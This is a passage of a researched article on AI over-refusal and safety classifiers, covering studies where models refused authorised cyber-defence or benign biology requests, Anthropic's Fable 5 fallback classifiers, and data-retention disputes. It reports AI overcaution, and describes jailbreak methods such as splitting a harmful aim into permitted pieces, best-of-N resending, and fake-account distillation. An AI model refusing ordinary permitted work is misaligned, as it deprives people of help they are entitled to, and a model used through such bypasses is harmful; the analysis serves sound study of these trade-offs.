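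In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in larger models. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, even though every student was taking part in an authorised exercise.

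The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned authorisation, for example by saying they were on the "blue team" of defenders, and 11.6% of the rest. That comparison alone doesn't show that mentioning authorisation causes refusals, since people may justify themselves mainly when they ask for something that sounds dangerous. Campbell and colleagues therefore had a language model remove the claim from the prompts, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

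Some of that fall may have other causes. In the paper's example, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords every five seconds "to train our cyber athletes". The rewritten prompt replaced that purpose with another harmless one, "to enhance our skills", and the new wording may have mattered as much as the missing claim. The paper also describes rewriting refused prompts, and a model might have answered some of those on a second attempt without any changes.

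The study's highest refusal rate, 50%, was for prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with attack terms such as "exploit" or "payload". The published percentages imply that this group contained only about ten prompts. All the rates are probably too high, because in a sample of 200 responses the automatic grader labelled 50% as refusals, while human reviewers labelled 35%.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may flag the subject as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. That association could be reasonable. Suppose 1% of people making an ambiguous request are abusers, and 30% of abusers claim to be authorised, compared with 10% of honest people. The claim then triples the odds that the person is an abuser, raising the probability from 1% to about 2.9%. The study doesn't show whether real abusers make such claims more often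 than honest people, because everyone in the competition was honest.

Avoiding suspicious words may not help a defender much. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. One that used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning scored 0.827, where 0.5 is guessing, while one that used only attack terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.572. The models seemed to respond to how closely a request resembled an attack, and defenders often have to discuss the same things as attackers. The models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware but none about analysing logs.

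### Motives and identities

Additional context can also make refusals more accurate. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) tested eight models on requests for help with research misconduct, using Claude Fable 5.1 to change one feature of each request at a time. Stating the user's personal motive raised refusals from 55% to 63%. Spelling out the facts that the user wanted to omit or misrepresent raised refusals from 49% to 65%. The extra refusals were correct because the requests were for misconduct.

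Refusals fell only from 44.2% to 41% when the request was rewritten to describe the aim as improving a document instead of misleading people, and that difference could easily be chance. Models should give roughly this little weight to a cover story, since anyone can invent one. The result doesn't show that these models would ignore a scientist's truthful explanation.

Context sometimes lowers refusals even when it is irrelevant to the request. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, refused right-leaning political requests less often when the simulated user was a man. Refusals also varied with the sports team the user supported, partly in line with how conservative that team's fans were, so mentioning a team could change whether a user got an answer.

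In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models persona prompts, which asked them to label a text as a particular person would, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman. When the task was to rate offensiveness, adding a persona raised refusals by 12 to 17 percentage points in four of the models. Across all tasks and models, the average refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a white one and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. The similar rates for Black and white personas suggest that any mention of race triggered many of the refusals.

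The choice of model affected refusals more than the persona did. The oldest Llama models refused most of the offensiveness prompts, while the newest Llama and Qwen models refused almost none. These personas described imagined people whose opinions the model had to predict, so the study is only indirect evidence about users who describe themselves.

These results don't support a general rule that users should withhold their reasons. The lawyer study used small models, and the cyber study used models from 2024. A current frontier model may well give more weight to a relevant and believable explanation.

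### Judging the answer instead of the purpose

Withholding context doesn't guarantee an answer either. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 1,100 prompts that human reviewers thought looked sensitive but were safe to answer with enough context. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had refused, so ordinary users would encounter far fewer refusals, but the results show that models can respond very differently to the same ambiguous prompts.

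The user's purpose can matter less if a developer trains the model to control what its answer contains. OpenAI calls this safe completion and used it for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem by comparing two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering calculation and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light". Neither user had stated a purpose, so the outcome depended only on the wording.

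During safe-completion training, the model receives a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score falls as the answer gives more practical help with serious harm. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked or offers a useful alternative. Suppose a fully detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. If a user clearly says they intend to cause harm, OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal, even of general information.

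Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's answer more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also did better than o3 on both measures, though those two models differed in many other ways.

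People who withhold their purpose should benefit, because they can get a general answer without justifying the question. The benefit may be smaller than the overall scores suggest. In the automated tests, helpfulness rose only slightly for requests with a harmless or unclear purpose, but by more than a point on a four-point scale for those labelled malicious. Some of these may have come from honest people, since OpenAI says its labelling leaned towards suspicion. A good alternative also scored three points out of four, though it may be of little use to someone who needs the original answer.

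The change can even leave an honest specialist worse off. o3 supplied the ignition calculations, but GPT-5 withheld them and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. o3's answer would have been more useful to a licensed fireworks technician, and explaining the request may not help if the detail itself is off limits.

### Asking before refusing

A model can also ask what the user means. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people about refusals in conversations about mental health and interviewed 16 of them, six who used chatbots for support and ten who were mental health professionals. The group is too small to show how common any view is, but the interviews describe in detail how a mistaken refusal feels.

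One man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which hadn't happened when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He said the exchange made him feel unsupported and uncertain about what would happen to his information. He would have preferred the chatbot to say what it thought he meant and ask whether that was right. Another user also wanted a chatbot to ask a question before refusing.

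The professionals compared this with their own work. One said that if a client asked where to find methamphetamine, she would ask what the person was seeking. Another described assessing suicide risk by asking about plans, means and earlier attempts, and becoming more concerned after each worrying answer. A chatbot that worked this way would collect evidence before deciding, whereas one with a single threshold has to decide from the opening message.

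Asking users to explain a request is a good way to clear up misunderstandings but a poor way to detect lies, because an abuser can invent a harmless answer. Questions are therefore most useful where a mistake would do limited harm. They can also leave a privacy-protective user worse off. A lawyer who never mentions a client attracts no notice, but replying "I can't tell you" to a direct question is an open refusal to answer, which people punished in the Harvard experiments.

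How much a user has to disclose depends on what the chatbot asks. The man with the drink could have confirmed that he was talking about ageing without revealing anything new, but answering a question about his job or medical history would have revealed personal information. Zhang and colleagues trained models to set out both the safe and the unsafe reading of an ambiguous request, answer the safe one in full, and invite the user to clarify the rest, so a user who doesn't clarify still gets the safe answer.

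## Claude Fable 5: a classifier set to block probably benign requests

A chatbot can ask what an ambiguous request means, but a classifier that screens requests before the chatbot answers can only pass or block them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately set such classifiers to block many requests it thought were probably harmless.

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Everyone else got Fable 5, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but with Fable 5 it blocked most requests in biology and chemistry because it feared that well-funded groups could use the model for dangerous research.

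In the Claude apps, a blocked request usually falls back to another model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and the conversation then stays on Opus. Anthropic's help page says that a user who switches back may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. Developers who use the API get no substitute answer unless they set one up. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges them for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers stop before any output appears. It says false positives are rarest in those categories.

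### The safety margin

Classifiers miss some harmful requests, and jailbreaks make them miss more. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests too, as a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, and the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also helps protect against minor jailbreaks, which may make a request look slightly safer than it is and get it past the boundary. If the boundary is set well within the range of harmless requests, a minor jailbreak gets the attacker only harmless or nearly harmless help, and getting help with a real attack takes a much stronger one.

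Anthropic later sorted cybersecurity requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What Anthropic intended |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test its security), writing exploits | Block until it can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
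| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis | Allow, though the safety margin catches some |

The safety margin consists mainly of the blocked requests in the last two rows. Under the cost rule from fraud detection, a wide margin means a low threshold. If Anthropic blocked every request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful, it would treat missing a harmful request as 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking a benign one. Fallback makes a low threshold easier to justify, because an honest user is better off with an answer from Opus than with no answer.

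### What "under 5% of sessions" counts

At launch, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Like the 0.05% figure for Constitutional Classifiers++, this includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it is only a rough ceiling on the false positive rate, the share of benign sessions that are flagged.

The average can also be low when the rate in one field is very high. Suppose 3% of 100,000 sessions concern biology, and the classifiers fire in 95% of those sessions and 1% of the others. Biologists would face a block almost every time, but the classifiers would fire in only 3,820 sessions (2,850 in biology and 970 elsewhere), or 3.8% of the total, which is still below 5%.

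The real figures probably followed this pattern, since Anthropic later wrote that it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, examined how this affected ordinary questions. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

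| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how the body recovers after intense exercise. The overall rate of 36% is not very informative because it depends on the mix of subjects chosen for the test. The gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, since each had only fifteen questions, but the gap between biology and mathematics is far too large for that.

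None of the computer security questions triggered a block, possibly because they asked for knowledge rather than code, but programming work did. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, and reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic now required 30-day data retention.

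According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus at the start of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!" with no files open. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, concluded from his report that the names of connected tools and the vocabulary of background instructions can trigger the classifier, whatever the user intends. If so, the classifier may have responded to signs of Famulare's field in his software before he asked anything.

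Anthropic had also added a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, and this one acted without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, called the visible filters "quite sensitive" but within Anthropic's rights, and objected to the hidden one. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised within days and decided to make the hidden safeguard visible. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warned that people can work around visible safeguards more easily, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. The change was probably still an improvement for honest users, who can rephrase a request or complain only if they know it was flagged.

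### The suspension and the return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including customers who would have been willing to show a passport.

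Anthropic disputes how dangerous the bypass was, and says it was minor and gave access only to routine defensive work. In one case, the Amazon researchers had obtained code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Even so, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the size of that increase.

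If Anthropic's account is right, the new classifier did little to prevent attacks, because other widely available models could already do what it blocked. It also gave programmers more false positives. But Anthropic needed to get the model back online, and for most programmers a stricter filter was surely better than no access to Fable 5.

### Fewer blocks from August

On 7 August Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts for comments, and retrained it on new data. Students and people asking about symptoms or lab results probably benefited most, and clinicians got more help too. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less.

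For every 100 biology fallbacks the original classifier caused, the new one would cause about 15. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, most of the other 85 were probably false positives, and the original classifier's precision in biology was roughly 15% at best.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The first figure probably refers to the August cut, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the biology safeguards are the same ones deployed with Fable 5.

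ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* calls the 60% drop in interventions a reduction in false positives, but interventions can also fall because a company decides to allow more. Anthropic did relax one rule, so anyone can now use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. The model still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often have only those.

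Anthropic also ran a test that came closer to measuring the actual false positive rate. It sampled cybersecurity traffic from two earlier Opus models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them each classifier blocked. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's or Claude Sonnet 5's. Anthropic had kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

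In one test in the system card, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless but sensitive prompts through the API, and 0.34% with the instructions it receives on Claude.ai. Anthropic ran the test without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the figures cover the model's own over-refusal and leave out the classifiers that cause fallbacks.

Fable 5.2, the current version, came out on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos instead.

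### Compared with the earlier Constitutional Classifiers

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards use the same two-stage design as Constitutional Classifiers++, which flagged only 0.05% of queries in its trial.

The 0.05% figure is a share of queries and the figure of almost 5% is a share of sessions, so together they don't show a hundredfold increase. If each session contained 20 queries and flags occurred at random, flagging 0.05% of queries would flag about 1% of sessions, and the increase would be fivefold at most.

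The change was much larger in chemistry. The first Constitutional Classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions, while Fable 5 blocked 9 of the 15 college chemistry questions in the anonymous test, or 60%. Anthropic had chosen to block most of chemistry instead of a narrow set of questions about weapons, so the increase doesn't mean that the technology had become worse.

### Launching early or waiting

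Anthropic defends its choice by arguing that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The model outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks, and sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the launch, similarly argues that the practical alternative to getting Opus in 5% of sessions was getting it in all of them.

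The dates support this argument. The better biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. If Anthropic had waited for it, programmers and lawyers would have gone without Fable 5 for about two months, and biologists would have used Opus during that time either way.

Critics reply that the blocks did damage. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. The anonymous test produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus, and according to its write-up, one such error can halt a larger automated job. Mowshowitz's comparison therefore fits someone chatting in the app better than it fits a company whose software stops halfway through a task.

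The need for time also doesn't fully explain why the first classifier blocked high-school biology. Anthropic could answer that attackers would make their requests look like whatever it exempts. That is a good reason to be careful with questions about viruses or toxins, but it would be hard to make weapons research look like a question about tall giraffes.

### Users who give no context

All these figures compare subjects or versions of the model, not people who explain their requests with people who don't. Explaining probably made little difference where the blocking was broadest. A classifier that stops almost all biology requests will stop a doctor whether or not they explain the question. Penetration testers were in the same position. Anthropic acknowledges that a legitimate test differs from an attack in who does it and with what authorisation, but it meant to block both until it could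 restrict access to people it trusted.

A more selective classifier can create a wider gap between block rates for explained and unexplained requests, because it has to find signs of harmlessness in the text. Suppose users send 1,000 harmless biology requests, 800 with an explanation and 200 without, and the original classifier blocks 95% of each group, or 950 in total. If its replacement blocks 80 of the explained requests and 62 of the unexplained ones, the number of fallbacks drops by 85%, but unexplained requests are now blocked 31% of the time, compared with 10% for explained ones. Anthropic's figure is equally consistent with this hypothetical case and with no gap.

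Its test on defensive sessions may not settle the matter either. A language model selected those sessions by their content, so it may have been more likely to miss defenders who never mentioned what their code was for.

Some evidence suggests that users aren't blocked just for not stating their purpose. Trajectory Labs, a company that tested Fable 5.1's safeguards for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce known exploits. The testers got furthest when they kept their overall aim to themselves and asked only for pieces of work that Anthropic's policy allows. When they stated the aim, the safeguards blocked them. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Honest users whose requests look harmless one by one can apparently also keep their purpose private, at least for now, but the test gives Anthropic a reason to become more suspicious of people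 who do.

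## Customers who refuse data retention or user identifiers

The testers who got furthest with Fable 5.1 asked only for pieces of work that Anthropic's policy allows. A classifier that scores each request on its own can easily miss a harmful plan split up this way, so AI companies want to keep conversations for a while and compare them. Some customers refuse, including hospitals and law firms with duties of confidentiality. Other businesses accept retention but don't tell the AI company which of their users sent which request.

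### What records add

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker resends a prompt with small changes, often hundreds of times, until a version gets through. If each version had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. A single blocked attempt looks much like an honest person's false positive, so the attack is easier to recognize from the whole series of nearly identical prompts.

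Attackers also spread their work over separate conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security worker could have good reasons to ask either question. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a real operation against about 50 organizations in which one AI agent assigned parts of the attack to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

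Records may help honest people too. OpenAI argues that wider context helps its systems distinguish legitimate work from misuse. A question about malware, for example, looks less alarming after months of routine hospital security work. But false positives can also accumulate over a longer record. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave an error rate when it announced its system for monitoring across requests.

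### Businesses that send no identifiers

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out rules for businesses that use GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber through its API. OpenAI rates the two models High and Critical for cybersecurity risk. If suspicious activity passes an unpublished threshold, OpenAI may cut off a business's access for seven days. It warns that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work. A business that wants access back sooner has to contact support.

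If a business sends OpenAI a safety identifier, a unique code for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization.

Suppose a privacy-minded app helps people check their phones for spyware. It has 10,000 users, and one of them uses it to write spyware.

| | No identifiers | One identifier per user |
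|---|---|---|
| Abusers suspended | 1 | 1 |
| Honest users suspended | 9,999 | 0 |
| Days of access honest users lose in a week-long suspension | 69,993 | 0 |

The classifier correctly detected one person's misuse, so OpenAI's statistics wouldn't count this suspension as a false positive, even though 9,999 honest people also lost the service. People who share an internet address can likewise be penalised for what one of them does.

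Without user identifiers, wrong flags against one user can also cut off everyone else. Suppose none of the app's 10,000 users are abusers, but each has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of wrongly passing the threshold. With identifiers, OpenAI would suspend one honest user a month on average. Without them, there would be a 63% chance each month that at least one user passed the threshold and all 10,000 lost access. The real risk could be higher because OpenAI couldn't tell whether 50 flags came from one person who kept trying to misuse the app or from 50 people who each had one request wrongly flagged.

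This risk is fairly easy to avoid, since OpenAI asks for a unique identifier, not a name. The app can give each account a random code and keep the list that links codes to people. OpenAI could then suspend a code without learning whose it was. A scrambled email address offers weaker protection if the app uses a standard method without a secret key, because anyone with a list of addresses could scramble them the same way and look for matches.

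Even a random user identifier lets OpenAI link one person's requests, and the text of those requests may reveal who the person is. An app without accounts has a harder choice, because issuing a new identifier at every visit lets a suspended abuser return at once, while a permanent one would let the app track visitors it may have promised not to track. The app's developers make that choice, and users may not know that a stranger's behaviour could lock them out.

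### Single blocked requests under zero data retention

Organizations with zero data retention (ZDR) face the same suspensions, and OpenAI also blocks individual requests from them. A suspicious request may return an error, sometimes after the model has written part of the answer.

Suppose a hospital's security team sends 1,000 honest requests about malware and the classifier wrongly flags ten. If the hospital accepts data retention, ten flags may be too few to trigger a suspension, and the team gets every answer. If the hospital has zero data retention, up to ten requests may go unanswered, and any one of these could stop an automated job halfway through.

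OpenAI's rules don't explain the difference, but it probably exists because the company can't review a ZDR customer's conversation later and so has to act at once. The difference is deliberate, as is OpenAI's wider blocking for people without ChatGPT accounts. It means that some mistakes affect ZDR customers more, but it doesn't show that the classifier makes more mistakes about them. OpenAI's vetting programme for cyber defenders doesn't resolve the problem either, because approval doesn't automatically include ZDR.

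Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements also have exceptions. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results under these agreements so that it can enforce its usage policy. If it doesn't also keep the conversation, a wrong flag can stay on record without the text that would disprove it. OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's arrangement, because the law requires it to report such material.

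### The dispute over 30 days

Until June 2026, a business with zero data retention (ZDR) terms could use Anthropic's best public model without letting anyone store its conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the model. The rule also covers Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. Businesses can still use less capable Claude models under their old ZDR terms.

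By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and they can't alter the log that records their access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Customers in regulated industries still found the rule hard to accept. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that it expected the policy to be unpopular and that the policy could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. The company still called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests."

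OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR until EFS was ready, and later extended this to Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this temporary option covers a customer's own internal business applications. The real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the option.

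That concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential, unless Anthropic considers the eligible customers unlikely to abuse the models. It probably does, since it knows who they are. A bank can keep its conversations private partly because it has identified itself, an assurance that someone who wants to withhold both identity and records can't offer.

### Where the data goes

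Both new systems still store conversations. The main change is where the data sits and who can read it.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer's cloud account under ZDR | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Encryption keys | Eligible customers can add their own | Customer | Customer, if it chooses |
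| What the AI company's staff can see | Flagged conversations, for approved reviewers | The alert's category and severity | No conversations |
| Who investigates a flag | Anthropic | Customer, though OpenAI decides on penalties | Customer |

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, describes OpenAI's process. When a safety classifier flags an exchange or the system selects it for a sample, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage, where they must stay for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but no copy of the content. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

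Automated systems then examine related exchanges together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this limited version to decide whether to act against the account. It is also developing an option that keeps the encrypted content on OpenAI's servers, under keys the customer controls.

With EFS, the customer stores the prompts and answers, and Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen an employee's login. When the systems detect a worrying pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec reports that it contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team retrieves the Safety Case and can check the original conversations in its own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's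 cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in that company's environment.

Either system is a real improvement for a hospital that worries about a breach at its AI supplier. Both help much less when a customer doesn't want a record to exist at all. A newsroom that uses OpenAI's system has to keep the selected exchanges for 30 days, and a court could order it to hand them over. Under the older form of ZDR, there might have been nothing to hand over.

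### The state of the rollouts

OpenAI promised a technical white paper in September and now, on its data-controls page, refers customers to an appendix of that paper. According to Convective, the phased rollout to API customers began on 22 September. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic had deployed EFS to its first customers, and by the next day Pogorelec was describing it as a public beta. EFS did not yet support Microsoft's Foundry platform.

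The terms of the OpenAI system also make the two companies look less far apart than they did in August. OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular customers from ZDR on particular models, with written notice in advance. It can then do either of two things:

- Under "Private Retention", it stores encrypted content on its own systems, and its staff don't review the content unless the law requires it.
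- Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI uses only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep conversations that its classifiers flag, and staff may read them.

OpenAI could withdraw a customer's zero data retention (ZDR) after a run of false positives, but it doesn't say how many flags that would take. The customer would keep using the model but lose the privacy arrangement that led them to choose it.

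### Correcting a wrong flag

Both companies say their systems provide both privacy and safety. The systems do reduce the conflict between the two, because fewer strangers can read a customer's conversations. But software still analyses those conversations, and someone has to notice its mistakes.

Suppose an AI company's monitoring flags 100 customers, of whom 20 are abusive and 80 are honest. If reviewers can read the conversations and correctly judge 95% of the honest customers, they clear 76 of them and leave four under suspicion. If the company sees only each flag's category and severity, it can't clear anyone by reading their conversations.

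OpenAI lets customers share relevant information in an appeal. Suppose 60 of the 80 honest customers do so and OpenAI clears them, while the other 20 honest customers and all the abusers share nothing. Half of the customers who stay silent are abusive, compared with a fifth of those originally flagged. The silent honest customers look worse because others explained themselves. The same thing happens to honest people who have no proof of purpose when most users start supplying it.

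Customers who don't appeal are likely to include those with the strongest reasons for zero data retention (ZDR). A law firm may be able to describe a flagged task in general terms, but if it can't show OpenAI a client's papers, OpenAI has to rely on that description. Appealing can therefore mean giving up the confidentiality that ZDR was meant to protect.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia similarly says that zero data retention (ZDR) moves the burden of investigating to the customer without removing it. He thinks the technology is feasible and that verification is the difficult part. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, also recognises the problem in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, which lists appeals among the open challenges.

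EFS handles wrong flags better in one respect, because the customer's own staff can read the conversation and dismiss the alert. Those staff may already have clearance to see legally privileged papers or patients' records. They also know whether a colleague was running an authorised security test, which an outsider might not be able to tell from the conversation.

However, this works only if the customer is honest and competent. A business planning an attack would receive a warning that the software had detected it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic also receives the alert. If Anthropic doesn't, a dishonest customer could ignore the warning, which would be a good reason to offer the system only to businesses Anthropic has checked.

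The arrangement also gives employees no privacy from their employer. A bank employee who suspects that the bank is hiding a security breach might ask Claude how attackers could have got in. If the monitoring flags those questions, the bank's own security team will investigate. The employee might be safer with a reviewer at Anthropic, who would be a stranger.

EFS doesn't address mistakes on single requests either. Anthropic says none of EFS's controls change how the model behaves, so a toxicologist at a company with EFS would presumably get the same fallbacks from Fable 5.2 as before.

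### What individuals can get

The companies offer these arrangements to businesses. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, organizations have to apply for EFS, and filling in the form doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage and need staff who can investigate alerts. At OpenAI, ZDR also requires approval, and customer-managed keys are currently available only to Enterprise and Edu workspaces that have a named account representative.

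Individual subscribers have much less control over retention. Axios reports that OpenAI's ZDR controls don't apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic's 30-day rule changed nothing for people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, because the company already kept their conversations. Anthropic says that when these users delete a chat, it disappears from their history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days. If they allow Anthropic to train on their chats, it may keep a de-identified version for up to five years.

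An individual could get some of the benefit of zero data retention (ZDR) by using an app whose developer has it. But for Fable models offered through other companies' products, Anthropic's terms mention extending ZDR only to those products' "eligible business customers". A freelance reporter would probably not qualify, even with the same duty to protect a source as a large newspaper that qualifies.

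The obstacle is practical as well as commercial, because EFS relies on a security team that can judge what someone else in the organization did. An individual subscriber has no such team, so the alert would go to the person under suspicion. OpenAI's design fits individuals better, because OpenAI receives a limited alert and can act on it without the customer's help. But a reporter contesting a wrong flag might still have to choose between losing the account and showing OpenAI the conversation.

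## Fake-account networks: what distrust of hidden origins gains

Some of the organisations that AI companies most want to keep out have thousands of accounts and replace any that a company bans, whereas a reporter who contests a wrong flag has only one account to lose. These organisations also hide where they are, which is the best argument for treating a hidden origin as a sign of abuse.

### What the companies found

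Much of the evidence concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a Chinese lab that wants to distill Claude needs accounts that seem to belong to someone elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three labs that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges. The labs used proxy services, which resell access to Claude. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

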